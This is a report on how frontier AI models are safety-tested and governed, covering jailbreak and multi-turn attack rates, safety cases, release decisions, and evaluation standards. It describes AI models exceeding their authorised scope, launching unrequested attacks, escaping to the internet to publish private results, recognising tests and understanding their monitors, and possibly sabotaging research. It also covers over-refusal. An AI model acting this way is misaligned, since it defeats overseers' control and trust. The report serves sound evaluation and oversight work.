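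When a developer combines several safeguards, testers have to check how much of the traffic each one covers. GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the jailbreaks in OpenAI's test. If a separate filter caught 90% of those answers, 0.85% of the jailbreaks would still work. If a fifth of the answers came from a product without the filter, the figure would rise to 2.4%. Both figures assume that requests that get past the model are no more likely than others to get past the filter, and testers can check this only by running the two safeguards together.

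### How long experts need

A refusal rate applies only to the attacks in the test, and a determined attacker will try others. AISI also measures how long its experts take to find a general way round a model's safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that safeguards are improving but that every system AISI tested was still vulnerable. The time needed is therefore more informative than a pass or fail, although it depends on the testers' skill and what they learned from earlier models. Once somebody publishes a method, the next attacker needs hardly any time, so a developer also has to show how quickly it can notice and fix a failure.

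Experts can also misjudge what they find. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US testing centre found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The centre first thought attackers couldn't use them, but after further analysis it built an attack that worked about half the time.

Safeguards for open-weight models have to keep working after users modify the model. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that it might not last after fine-tuning. A developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so it needs to test before release whether its safeguards still work after fine-tuning.

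### Why single prompts and refusal rates mislead

Anthropic criticised common safeguard tests in a paper published on 13 November 2026, partly because refusing isn't always the safe response. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* gives the paper's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. Such a model would score well on a refusal test but fail to direct a person in crisis to human help. In biology and cyber security, Anthropic wants models to answer legitimate questions but leave out the operational details that could enable harm.

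The other main problem is that a model may respond well at first but badly later in the conversation. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and reply to the tested model, so the conversation can develop differently each time. According to Business Standard, the tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. Anthropic also wants developers to count needless refusals, and to distinguish tests that observe behaviour from tests of whether a particular change caused it. For example, to show that a new filter works, a developer would need to run the same test with and without it.

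If one inappropriate reply makes a whole conversation count as a failure, longer conversations will have higher failure rates. For example, if each reply has a 3% chance of being inappropriate, independently of the others, a conversation with ten replies has a 26% chance of failing. Testers should therefore report how long the conversations were.

Tests by the technology company Cisco suggest that conversations also make individual failures more likely. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports results for 15 closed models. Multi-turn attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded nearly 25% of the time, about nine times the rate for single prompts. Cisco's totals come to about five attacks per conversation. Five independent attempts at the single-prompt rate would produce a failure in only about 13% of conversations, so repetition alone probably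 doesn't explain the increase.

The two kinds of test also ranked the models differently. Anthropic's Claude models did best on single prompts, but in conversations attacks on them succeeded 11 to 16% of the time, compared with about 8% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had a failure rate of 88% in conversations with reasoning switched off, and switching it on reduced that rate by more than 40 percentage points.

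Grading whole conversations takes a lot of work, so developers usually have another model do it. Anthropic warns that AI graders can miss harmful information and give higher scores to long answers and to models from their own developer. A grader might accept an answer because it includes a warning, even if dangerous instructions follow.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. It requires a developer to state what must be true for that claim to hold, which a list of test scores doesn't do. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* lists initial guidelines for safety cases during training, covering technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of earlier incidents.

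Suppose a developer wants to release a coding agent that will carry out 10 million tasks, and the main worry is that it will attack computers outside its task. A simplified safety case might look like this:

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| In tests, the model attempts such an attack in at most 1 in 10,000 tasks | About 30,000 varied test runs without an attempt |
| **Weakest premise:** the model behaves no worse in ordinary use | Records of the model's work inside the company |
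| Monitors stop 95% of attempts before they do harm | Tests on recorded and staged incidents |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | A judgement about likely damage and benefits |

Under the first three premises, there could be up to 1,000 attempts, and 50 would get past the monitors. If attempts were ten times as common in ordinary use as in tests, there could be up to 10,000, and 500 would get through. The monitors could also be less effective than they seemed, because a model that recognises a test may understand how the company monitors it. If the monitors stopped only 80% of the 10,000 attempts, 2,000 would get through.

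Anthropic acknowledges both weaknesses. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic said in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently, and understand their monitoring better, than researchers believe. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic and intends to keep several parallel lines of argument. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) go further in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, arguing that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities or reliably assess the risks from autonomous systems, and so shouldn't be the main way of ensuring safety.

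The main objection to safety cases is that the developer both writes and judges the argument. It chooses which harms to include, what evidence to collect and how much risk to accept. An outside review can help even when it doesn't change the conclusion. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method of Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. However, Anthropic's policy commits the company only to "work towards a practice of" seeking full public review. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks are acceptable. The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of independent verification and of required safety evidence before release.

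### Three decisions in 2026

Three decisions from September 2026 show how the response depends on the kind of danger:

| Model | Main concern | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | People could use its Critical cyber ability for attacks | Release in stages, with the strongest cyber functions limited to trusted testers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The model itself might exceed its instructions | Withhold |
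| Claude Opus 5.5 | People could use it to make known biological or chemical weapons | Release with the protections for CB-1 |

OpenAI could restrict access to GPT-6 Astra because the main danger depended on who used its cyber functions. Restricting access wouldn't have solved the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, so even a trustworthy customer could have set off an incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra as a way to get more time to meet the company's safety standards.

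GPT-6 Astra had a similar fault. It carried out unrequested attacks in 29.2% of AISI's simulated runs with OpenAI's classifiers switched off. Without comparable results for both models, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse or OpenAI had become stricter. The second is plausible, because OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports why Anthropic restricts what people can ask its models about biology. The reasoning dates from shortly before the release of Opus 5.5 and covers the company's latest models in general. Anthropic was confident that its 2025 models couldn't meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but it can't give the same assurance about current ones. It therefore restricts requests about a wide range of research that could serve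 either medicine or weapons. This is a reasonable response to uncertain evidence, but much of the burden falls on legitimate biologists.

### Why release is too late for some tests

A model can do harm before the public has access to it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists three ways: employees could misuse the model, thieves could steal it, or it could take harmful actions on its own. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that evaluators often work with versions that lack the public model's safeguards. The article adds that a model that writes research code could sabotage experiments, including those meant to test its successors.

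Using a model inside the company can also reveal problems that tests miss, though these failures can have real consequences. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that it had let some employees use an unreleased model built for very long tasks. According to Transformer, the model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and published them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use exposed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations hadn't caught. The company paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned.

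In its November account, OpenAI divides a model's development into three stages and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next one. In the research stage, models train without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out, because it doesn't yet trust a model's alignment. In the internal stage, employees use the model for practical work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same account, explains that the risk rises here because staff can connect the model to the wider internet and the company's messages and code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring. In the external stage, people outside the company get access.

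Safeguards at the research stage have failed at least once. On 20 September, a configuration flaw gave a model in training limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of receiving a command, but a person or program first has to notice the problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported in August that OpenAI had designed its monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 180 actions in 30 minutes, compared with three or four in 35 seconds.

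AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also argues that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. The institute wants to develop better practices with companies rather than impose requirements. It had to improve its own practices too, and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its agents acted against real people in July. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute had made the changes it promised after the incident and could resume most of its work.

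### Time pressure and independence

Outside evaluators may have only a few weeks to test a model before its launch. A US executive order of June 2026 calls for participating developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. Thirty days is enough for automated tests and some red teaming, but not for an eight-week laboratory trial like the one in 2025. Developers could start the slower tests on earlier checkpoints, but further training might outdate the results.

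Developers also have a financial reason to interpret uncertain evidence in favour of a launch, and they can change their own rules. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its next safety level, ASL-4, by the time a model reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when Anthropic released its first ASL-3 model in May 2025, the policy gave capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests Anthropic had promised. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy in October 2024. A rule that the company can rewrite is weak protection against commercial pressure, although updating a policy can be sensible.

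David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that AI companies weren't nearly careful enough and that new rules wouldn't be sufficient without a change of culture.

Independent evaluators need secure funding and access as well as expertise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money. It also criticises the executive order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. In Britain, developers give AISI access to their models voluntarily. According to the Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the institute was testing the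 latest models in October, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers.

Embedded evaluators could reduce the time pressure by working inside a company throughout development. OpenAI's four agreements of 16 November are a start, because they cover training and internal use. But as thezvi points out, none of them includes a check on whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment it had proposed. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight more weeks of work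 in early 2027, when Transluce would also receive information on how test results affect release decisions.

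## ISO and other formal standards

Two evaluators can test the same model carefully and still report different scores because they used different prompts, token limits, hosts or graders. Formal standards could remove some of these differences. A formal standard is a document that sets out terms, requirements or methods and has been approved by a recognised body through a set procedure. Several now exist for AI, but the best-known ones cover how organisations manage AI systems, not how to measure a model's ability to help with a biological weapon or a cyber attack.

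### When two results agree

Measurement is interoperable when two competent testers who follow the same procedure on the same model get results that agree within a stated uncertainty. Laboratories in other fields often check this with a ratio:

Eₙ = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and U₁ and U₂ are the margins of their 95% intervals. The results agree if the ratio is 1 or less. If one tester reports 62% ± 7 points and another reports 53% ± 7, the ratio is 0.91 and the results agree. If both margins were 3 points, the ratio would be 2.1 and the results would disagree. Because results with wide margins pass this check more easily, testers must also decide how much uncertainty they can tolerate. If both testers used the same questions, their margins should leave out the error from the choice of questions, which affects both scores alike.

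To reach this kind of agreement, testers need shared terms. "Success rate" could mean the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in five attempts. Testers also need shared procedures for anything that can change a score, such as which tools a model gets and how a grader marks its answers.

Shared reference materials let testers check their own equipment. A water laboratory can measure a sample with a known lead content, and look for a fault if it gets the wrong answer. An AI tester could do the same with an open-weight model and a set of tasks on which several laboratories have already agreed the score. If the agreed score is 60% and the tester gets 45%, the tester's software or settings are probably at fault. The reference has to be a fixed copy of the weights, since a company can change a hosted model without notice. It will also become outdated,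 because testers can't use a model that stops working on a task after a million tokens to find out that their scaffolding breaks down at ten million.

Acceptance limits define which results are good enough. Two institutes could agree that a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks but disagree about whether its developer should release it, because the release decision depends on how much harm people will accept. Testers can therefore make their measurements comparable before governments or companies agree on a limit.

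### How ISO makes a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop AI standards through a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies. The subcommittee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating members, 26 observing members and more than 800 contributing experts. By September 2025 the subcommittee had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more.

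BSI, the British standards body, divides standards development into proposal, drafting, public comment, comment resolution, approval and publication. At ISO, national standards bodies vote on whether to start a project, a working group writes the drafts, and the national bodies then comment and vote again. A full international standard needs broad consensus. For subjects that are still developing, ISO also publishes technical specifications, which go through fewer rounds of voting.

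The last steps for a technical specification can take about half a year, and earlier steps can take much longer. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-2* (2025) dates the draft of a 34-page overview of AI testing to 26 May 2025, and ISO published the final version in November. Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* shows that ISO registered a project on red teaming on 15 April 2025. A page with the same title from DIN, the German standards body, still listed it as an approved work item in August 2026. If AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months held over those 16 months, the best models would have become able to complete hacking tasks more than ten times as long.

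A proposal can also return to an earlier stage. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC NP 26200* shows a proposed standard for evaluating large language models at stage 10.60, the end of voting on a new project, on 9 December 2025. Seven weeks later, the institute's *ISO/IEC PWI 26200* listed it as a preliminary item again. Neither listing gives a reason, but the proposal presumably failed to win approval as a full project.

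### What the AI documents cover

| Document | Subject | Status | Help in comparing test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Terms and concepts | Published in 2022; draft amendment in 2025 | Shared vocabulary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI in an organisation | Published in 2023 | Little direct help |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on AI risk management | First published in 2023 | A common way to organise risk work |
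| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality model for AI systems | First published in 2023 | Shared names for qualities such as robustness |
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Measuring performance on AI tasks | In progress in the 2025 plan | Shared performance measures |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 | Guidance on choosing tests |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Approved project in August 2026 | Planned guidance on methods and reporting |
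| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Quality of systems that generate text | Approved project in June 2026 | Planned methods for benchmarks and red teaming |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that audit AI management systems | Published in July 2025 | Little direct help |

The vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, needed updating within a few years. A draft amendment (ISO/IEC, 2025) adds "generative AI", which it defines as a field of research and development, and "generative AI system", which refers to a system that produces new content. Most people use "generative AI" to mean a product, and testers who do the same would be departing from the draft.

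The original version of 4213 covered classification, in which a model sorts items into categories and testers count the errors. This method suits a bank's fraud detector better than an agent attacking a network, because the agent can succeed by many routes. SC 42 is now extending the document to other AI tasks.

The published overview of testing (ISO, 2025) applies an older series of software-testing standards to AI. Testers choose techniques based on a system's risks, much as a threat model guides the choice of evaluations. The overview could help two institutes design their testing similarly, but it doesn't supply the virology questions or practice networks they would need to get the same score.

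The red-teaming document will cover definitions, attack routes, planning and reporting for all types of AI system. Refusal rates would be easier to interpret if red teams reported them in the same way, though the results would still depend on each team's skill.

Part 8 comes closest to interoperable measurement. Singapore proposed it in April 2026 to make benchmark and red-teaming results more reproducible and comparable. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind for generative AI. According to ISO, a working group had prepared a draft by June. However, the standard's title limits it to systems that take text prompts and return text, and BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* gives chatbots and summarisation as examples. Agents that run commands and use tools for hours, the kind that worry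 cyber testers most, seem to fall largely outside this scope.

Other parts of the series are further away. The 36-month list in SC 42's 2025 plan includes a standard on testing machine-learning systems that don't keep learning. The plan puts a standard on systems that do keep learning at five years or more.

### What a certificate establishes

To gain certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation has to set up a management system for AI, in which it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits its own work and corrects problems. An outside certification body then checks whether the system meets the standard's requirements and whether staff follow it. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for these bodies to the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, because their auditors need specialised knowledge of AI.

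A certificate is good evidence that the organisation has a process for AI risks and uses it. This can matter for safety, because better checks on changes might prevent accidents like OpenAI's on 20 September, when a configuration flaw gave a model in training limited internet access.

A certificate does not measure a model's biological or cyber ability. If a certified company released a translation model and later a model that could write working browser attacks, the same certificate could cover the management of both. An auditor could ask whether the company had a procedure for testing cyber ability and acted on the result, but wouldn't normally repeat the tests. A company could therefore keep its certificate while following a procedure that used weak prompts and gave the model too few tokens.

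Individual products can in principle be certified. According to SC 42's plan, product certification schemes can incorporate 42006, and the subcommittee has a joint working group on such schemes with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment. A scheme that tests for dangerous abilities would also need tests that give the same result when different certifiers run them.

### What AI testers could borrow from laboratories

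Laboratories that test food, steel or blood have dealt with this problem for decades. ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for their competence, requires them to be impartial, use methods they have shown to be suitable, evaluate the uncertainty of their results and keep records that would let someone repeat the work. An accreditation body assesses each laboratory and lists the tests it is competent to perform. Accreditation is therefore much closer to what a reader of AI test results needs than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is.

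An AI laboratory would find it hardest to show that its methods are suitable. A chemist can test a new method on a sample of known composition, but nobody has a model whose true ability to help a novice make a weapon is known. The laboratory would also have to recheck its method whenever it changed the tasks or scaffolding. Accreditation for a set of chemistry questions wouldn't show that the same staff could run a simulated attack on a company network.

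ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for organisations that run proficiency tests, in which several laboratories independently test the same item and the organiser compares their results. The organiser could give every laboratory identical weights for an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model would have to give them all access to the same checkpoint. If all the laboratories used the developer's machines, the comparison would not show differences between hosts. Giving secret questions to more laboratories also makes a leak more likely.

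Proficiency tests evaluate laboratories, whereas ISO 5725 mainly covers the precision of test methods. It distinguishes repeatability, which is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test under the same conditions, from reproducibility, which is how closely they agree when different laboratories use the same method with their own staff and equipment.

Some institutional links for borrowing these methods already exist. According to ISO, SC 42 exchanges documents with CASCO, which is responsible for 17025 and 17043, and ISO's committee on statistical methods can access SC 42's documents.

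### Three laboratories, one model

In this invented example, three laboratories each run the same 200 tasks on the same model four times:

| Laboratory | Scores in four runs (%) | Mean (%) | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58, 60, 62, 60 | 60 | 2.7 |
| B | 60, 66, 64, 62 | 63 | 6.7 |
| C | 52, 50, 53, 49 | 51 | 3.3 |

The variation within laboratories is the average of the last column, about 4.2. The three means have a variance of 39, but they would differ a little by chance even if the laboratories were identical. To find the variation between laboratories, the organiser subtracts that part:

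between-laboratory variance = variance of means − within-laboratory variance / runs per laboratory

This gives 39 − 4.2/4, or about 37.9. The standard deviation for repeatability is √4.2, or 2.1 points. For reproducibility it is √(4.2 + 37.9), or 6.5 points.

Multiplying each standard deviation by 2.8 gives a limit that the difference between two single runs should exceed only 5% of the time. The limit is about 6 points for runs in the same laboratory and about 18 points for runs in different laboratories. So if laboratory A reported 60% for one company's model and laboratory B reported 75% for another's, with one run each, the 15-point gap could come entirely from differences between the laboratories.

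More runs wouldn't solve this problem. Laboratory C could repeat the test a hundred times and become very confident in a score near 51%. But suppose its staff compare methods with the other laboratories, discover that their host had truncated the model's context, and get an average of 59% after fixing it. If their runs vary as much as before, the limit for runs in different laboratories falls from 18 points to about 8.

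Three laboratories are enough to show the calculation but far too few to estimate the variation between them. In the original example, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation of the laboratory means runs from about 3 to 39 points. Agreement among the laboratories also doesn't establish construct validity, since all three could consistently measure the wrong ability.

Elicitation makes it harder to decide what the laboratories should have in common. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lets evaluators adapt their prompts to a model, but if each laboratory tunes its own, differences in staff skill add to the variation between laboratories. Requiring one prompt would reduce that variation but might make every laboratory underestimate the model's capabilities. A compromise would be to give every laboratory the same questions for tuning prompts,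 the same working time and the same token limit, then let each find its own best prompt.

### How European law relies on standards

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but much of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies can choose to sign the Code to help show that they comply with the law. According to the International Network's guide, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result reflects what the testers set out to measure rather than a fault such as a broken tool or leaked answers.

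The Code also requires elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and match the capabilities of likely attackers, according to *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Signatories must also use qualified independent evaluators unless they have already shown a model to be comparably safe or can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that these evaluators should get adequate access, which can include a model's chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.

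These requirements are demanding, but the reproducibility principle doesn't specify how closely two results must agree. A developer that reruns its own program on its own machines has tested only what ISO 5725 calls repeatability. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) compiles practices from fields ranging from statistics to biology that may help evaluators meet all three requirements. These are preliminary suggestions, not a settled method that a regulator could enforce.

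Harmonised European standards have more legal force. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, then reviews the results. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that once the Official Journal lists a standard, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. But the Commission's request for AI standards concerns high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, so even if the standards had arrived on time, they wouldn't have provided a test for weapons-related abilities in a general-purpose model.

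The standards were late. adamleonsmith, a newsletter on AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, limited resources, the need for consensus in a very large committee, and legal requirements that existing international work didn't cover. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted a faster procedure. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft approved in the first vote can proceed without a final vote, with any comments held for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the measures could undermine consensus.

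EN 18286, on quality management systems for AI providers, was the first standard to emerge. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it sets requirements for an organisation's processes. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it a fundamental step towards compliance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it became applicable on 14 October.

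The delay has already changed the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late standards as one reason compliance was more burdensome than expected. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and those for AI safety components in regulated products to August 2028, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several standards may not be ready until April 2027, so the Commission is drafting guidelines in case they take even longer. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

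### Standardising now or later

Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024), fellows at RAND, pointed out that the EU required evaluations of the most capable models although no standards existed to promote the quality or legitimacy of those evaluations. This is a strong reason to start drafting standards now, because without a shared method, each developer largely chooses the test by which regulators and the public will judge its model. Drafting and voting also take years, and waiting for the science to mature would add to that delay.

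A formal standard could require testers to keep using outdated methods, because testing methods are still changing. If ISO had set a limit of 2.5 million tokens for hacking tasks in early 2025, testers who followed it would have understated the leading models' time horizon sevenfold compared with a limit of 50 million tokens, according to AISI's estimates a year later. A developer could have defended the lower figure as officially approved. Naming a particular benchmark in a standard would also be risky, because developers could train their models for it.

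Both arguments apply more strongly to some parts of a standard than to others. Rules for reporting token limits, software versions and uncertainty are useful whatever the model can do, so there is little reason to delay them. Tasks, budgets and acceptance limits need more frequent revision, so they fit better in guidance that a national institute can update on its own, such as NIST's AI 800-2. Laboratories can also start comparing their results before any standard exists. The comparisons would show which settings cause the largest disagreements, and a standards committee could begin with those.

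## National AI institutes and joint testing

Some governments have begun to compare their test results. Ten of them, counting the European Union as one, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Since 2024 its members have tested models together, written guidance and shared software. They have made the most progress on simple automated tests. Britain and the United States do most of the joint work on the hardest tests, such as simulated attacks on a computer network, and relations between the two were strained in 2026.

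### What an institute adds

A developer knows its own model better than any outsider, but it may know little about how a hostile state or a weapons programme works. Government staff with security clearances can base test tasks on real threats and judge whether a model's answers would help an attacker, without telling the company what they know. This is especially useful for nuclear weapons, which OpenAI leaves out of its tested domains.

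An institute can also use tasks the developer has never seen and give the same tasks to models from several companies. If two companies each publish a score from their own practice network, a reader can't tell whether a difference comes from the models or from the networks. AISI avoids this problem by running both models on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack.

All of this helps with a release decision only if the institute gets the model early enough, which in both countries depends on the developers' consent.

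### Voluntary agreements

The American centre announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements cover testing before release and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre has renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports.

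British and foreign developers give AISI access voluntarily. In September 2026 its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release but did not have Anthropic's latest model. He argued that AISI's relationships with companies still let it test a range of models that represent big jumps in ability across the industry. That may be enough to follow the general trend, but it doesn't help anyone who has to judge a model AISI hasn't tested.

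Money limits the American centre more than the British one. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Split among five developers, that is $2 million each, with nothing left for testing Chinese models or writing guidance. Running a large set of agent tasks can cost about $1 million, half of one developer's share, even at Mistral Large 4's list price. Developers may well give the centre free access, but it would still have to pay for staff and for building the tasks.

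### Three joint exercises

The Network held its first joint testing exercise in November 2024, the month it was established, and its second in February 2025. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. They wanted to know whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages (Australia's Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The members concluded from these early exercises that small changes in method can greatly affect results.

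The third exercise, in July 2025, was the largest and tested AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants from nine of the Network's ten members, all except the United States. They were more interested in the method than in the models, and they withheld the models' names.

Singapore led the first half of the exercise, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models worked as agents on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, using about 1,200 simulated tools. Two other models graded their conduct, and people who spoke the languages checked the grades. In their best languages, one agent behaved safely about 57% of the time and the other about 35%. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, the best rates had been about 99%. Because the models, topics and amounts of data differed between the two exercises, the participants treat the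 drop only as a sign that agents may be harder to make safe.

The two grading models disagreed with the human graders on about 23% and 28% of the agents' runs. For most languages, the models were more lenient than people because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. If people judged 40% of an agent's runs safe, and every disagreement were a run the grading model wrongly passed, the two models would rate 63% and 68% of the runs safe. The real distortion would be smaller, since the models also wrongly fail some runs. Even so, a laboratory that relied on one of these models could report a much higher share of safe runs for the same agent than one that relied on people.

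In the other half, on hacking, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. They began with the same settings: ten attempts per task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is). Each then changed some of the settings to see what happened:

| Change | Effect on the two models |
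|---|---|
| Higher temperature | One became less accurate; the other hardly changed |
| Different maximum number of attempts | They responded differently |
| Token limit doubled to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| One prompt or tool changed | No significant effect on overall success |

Two of the four changes made little difference, so these results only partly support the warning about small changes. But UK AISI acknowledges that the exercise had few models, few variations and limited statistical power, so it could have missed moderate effects. The finding about tokens was also soon out of date, because within a year AISI and Irregular had found that recent models gained from much higher token limits.

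Faults in the test computers may have mattered more than any of the settings. The models encountered them on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. If a model solved 40 of 100 tasks, for example, and faults affected 40% of its 60 failures, that would be 24 tasks. If it would have solved half of those on a working machine, its score should have been 52%. The participants note that every affected task still had another solution, which a more capable model would probably have found. Such faults can therefore make an older model look further behind a newer one than it is.

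The summary gives no figure for how closely the three institutes' results agreed when they used identical settings. That figure would be the most useful one for a standards committee, because it would separate differences between laboratories from differences between methods.

### What the guidance covers

In January 2026, the American centre published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, for technical staff who test models with automated benchmarks. It covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March. NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version, and the Network's guidance, completed in July, still cites the draft.

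The Network wrote its document for third-party evaluators and finished it in time for a meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It builds on the NIST draft and adds more detail on elicitation, including the rule that testers should tune prompts on different items from those they report. The main recommendations are:

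| Stage | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|
| Objectives | Decide why they are testing and define what they want to measure before they start |
| Protocol | Score every model in the same way, and record each change to prompts or settings and its effect |
| Code | Number the versions of an evaluation, so that anyone can trace a result to the version that produced it |
| Logs | Keep the full inputs and outputs, the grader's own records, the model version, the provider and the settings |
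| Reporting | Give the uncertainty of each score, and mention any sign that the model recognised the test |

The advice on logs probably improves comparability the most. When two institutes get different scores, they can't tell why from the averages, but they might find in the logs that one host cut the model's answers short. Identical settings don't guarantee matching scores, since a model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, depending, for example, on how the provider groups requests from different customers.

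The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science deliberately limited its guidance to existing evaluations that a program or a model can score, because new evaluators are likely to start with automated tests. The guidance does not cover building new evaluations, interpreting results, red teaming, propensity evaluations, expert assessments or uplift studies. The Network says that many of the same practices apply to agents, but refers readers to other sources, including the NIST draft, for scaffolding and isolation.

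An evaluator could therefore use this guidance for a question set like DualChem, but it would help much less with The Last Ones, a jailbreak test or a laboratory trial with novices. Developers rely most on the latter three kinds of test when a model is close to a threshold.

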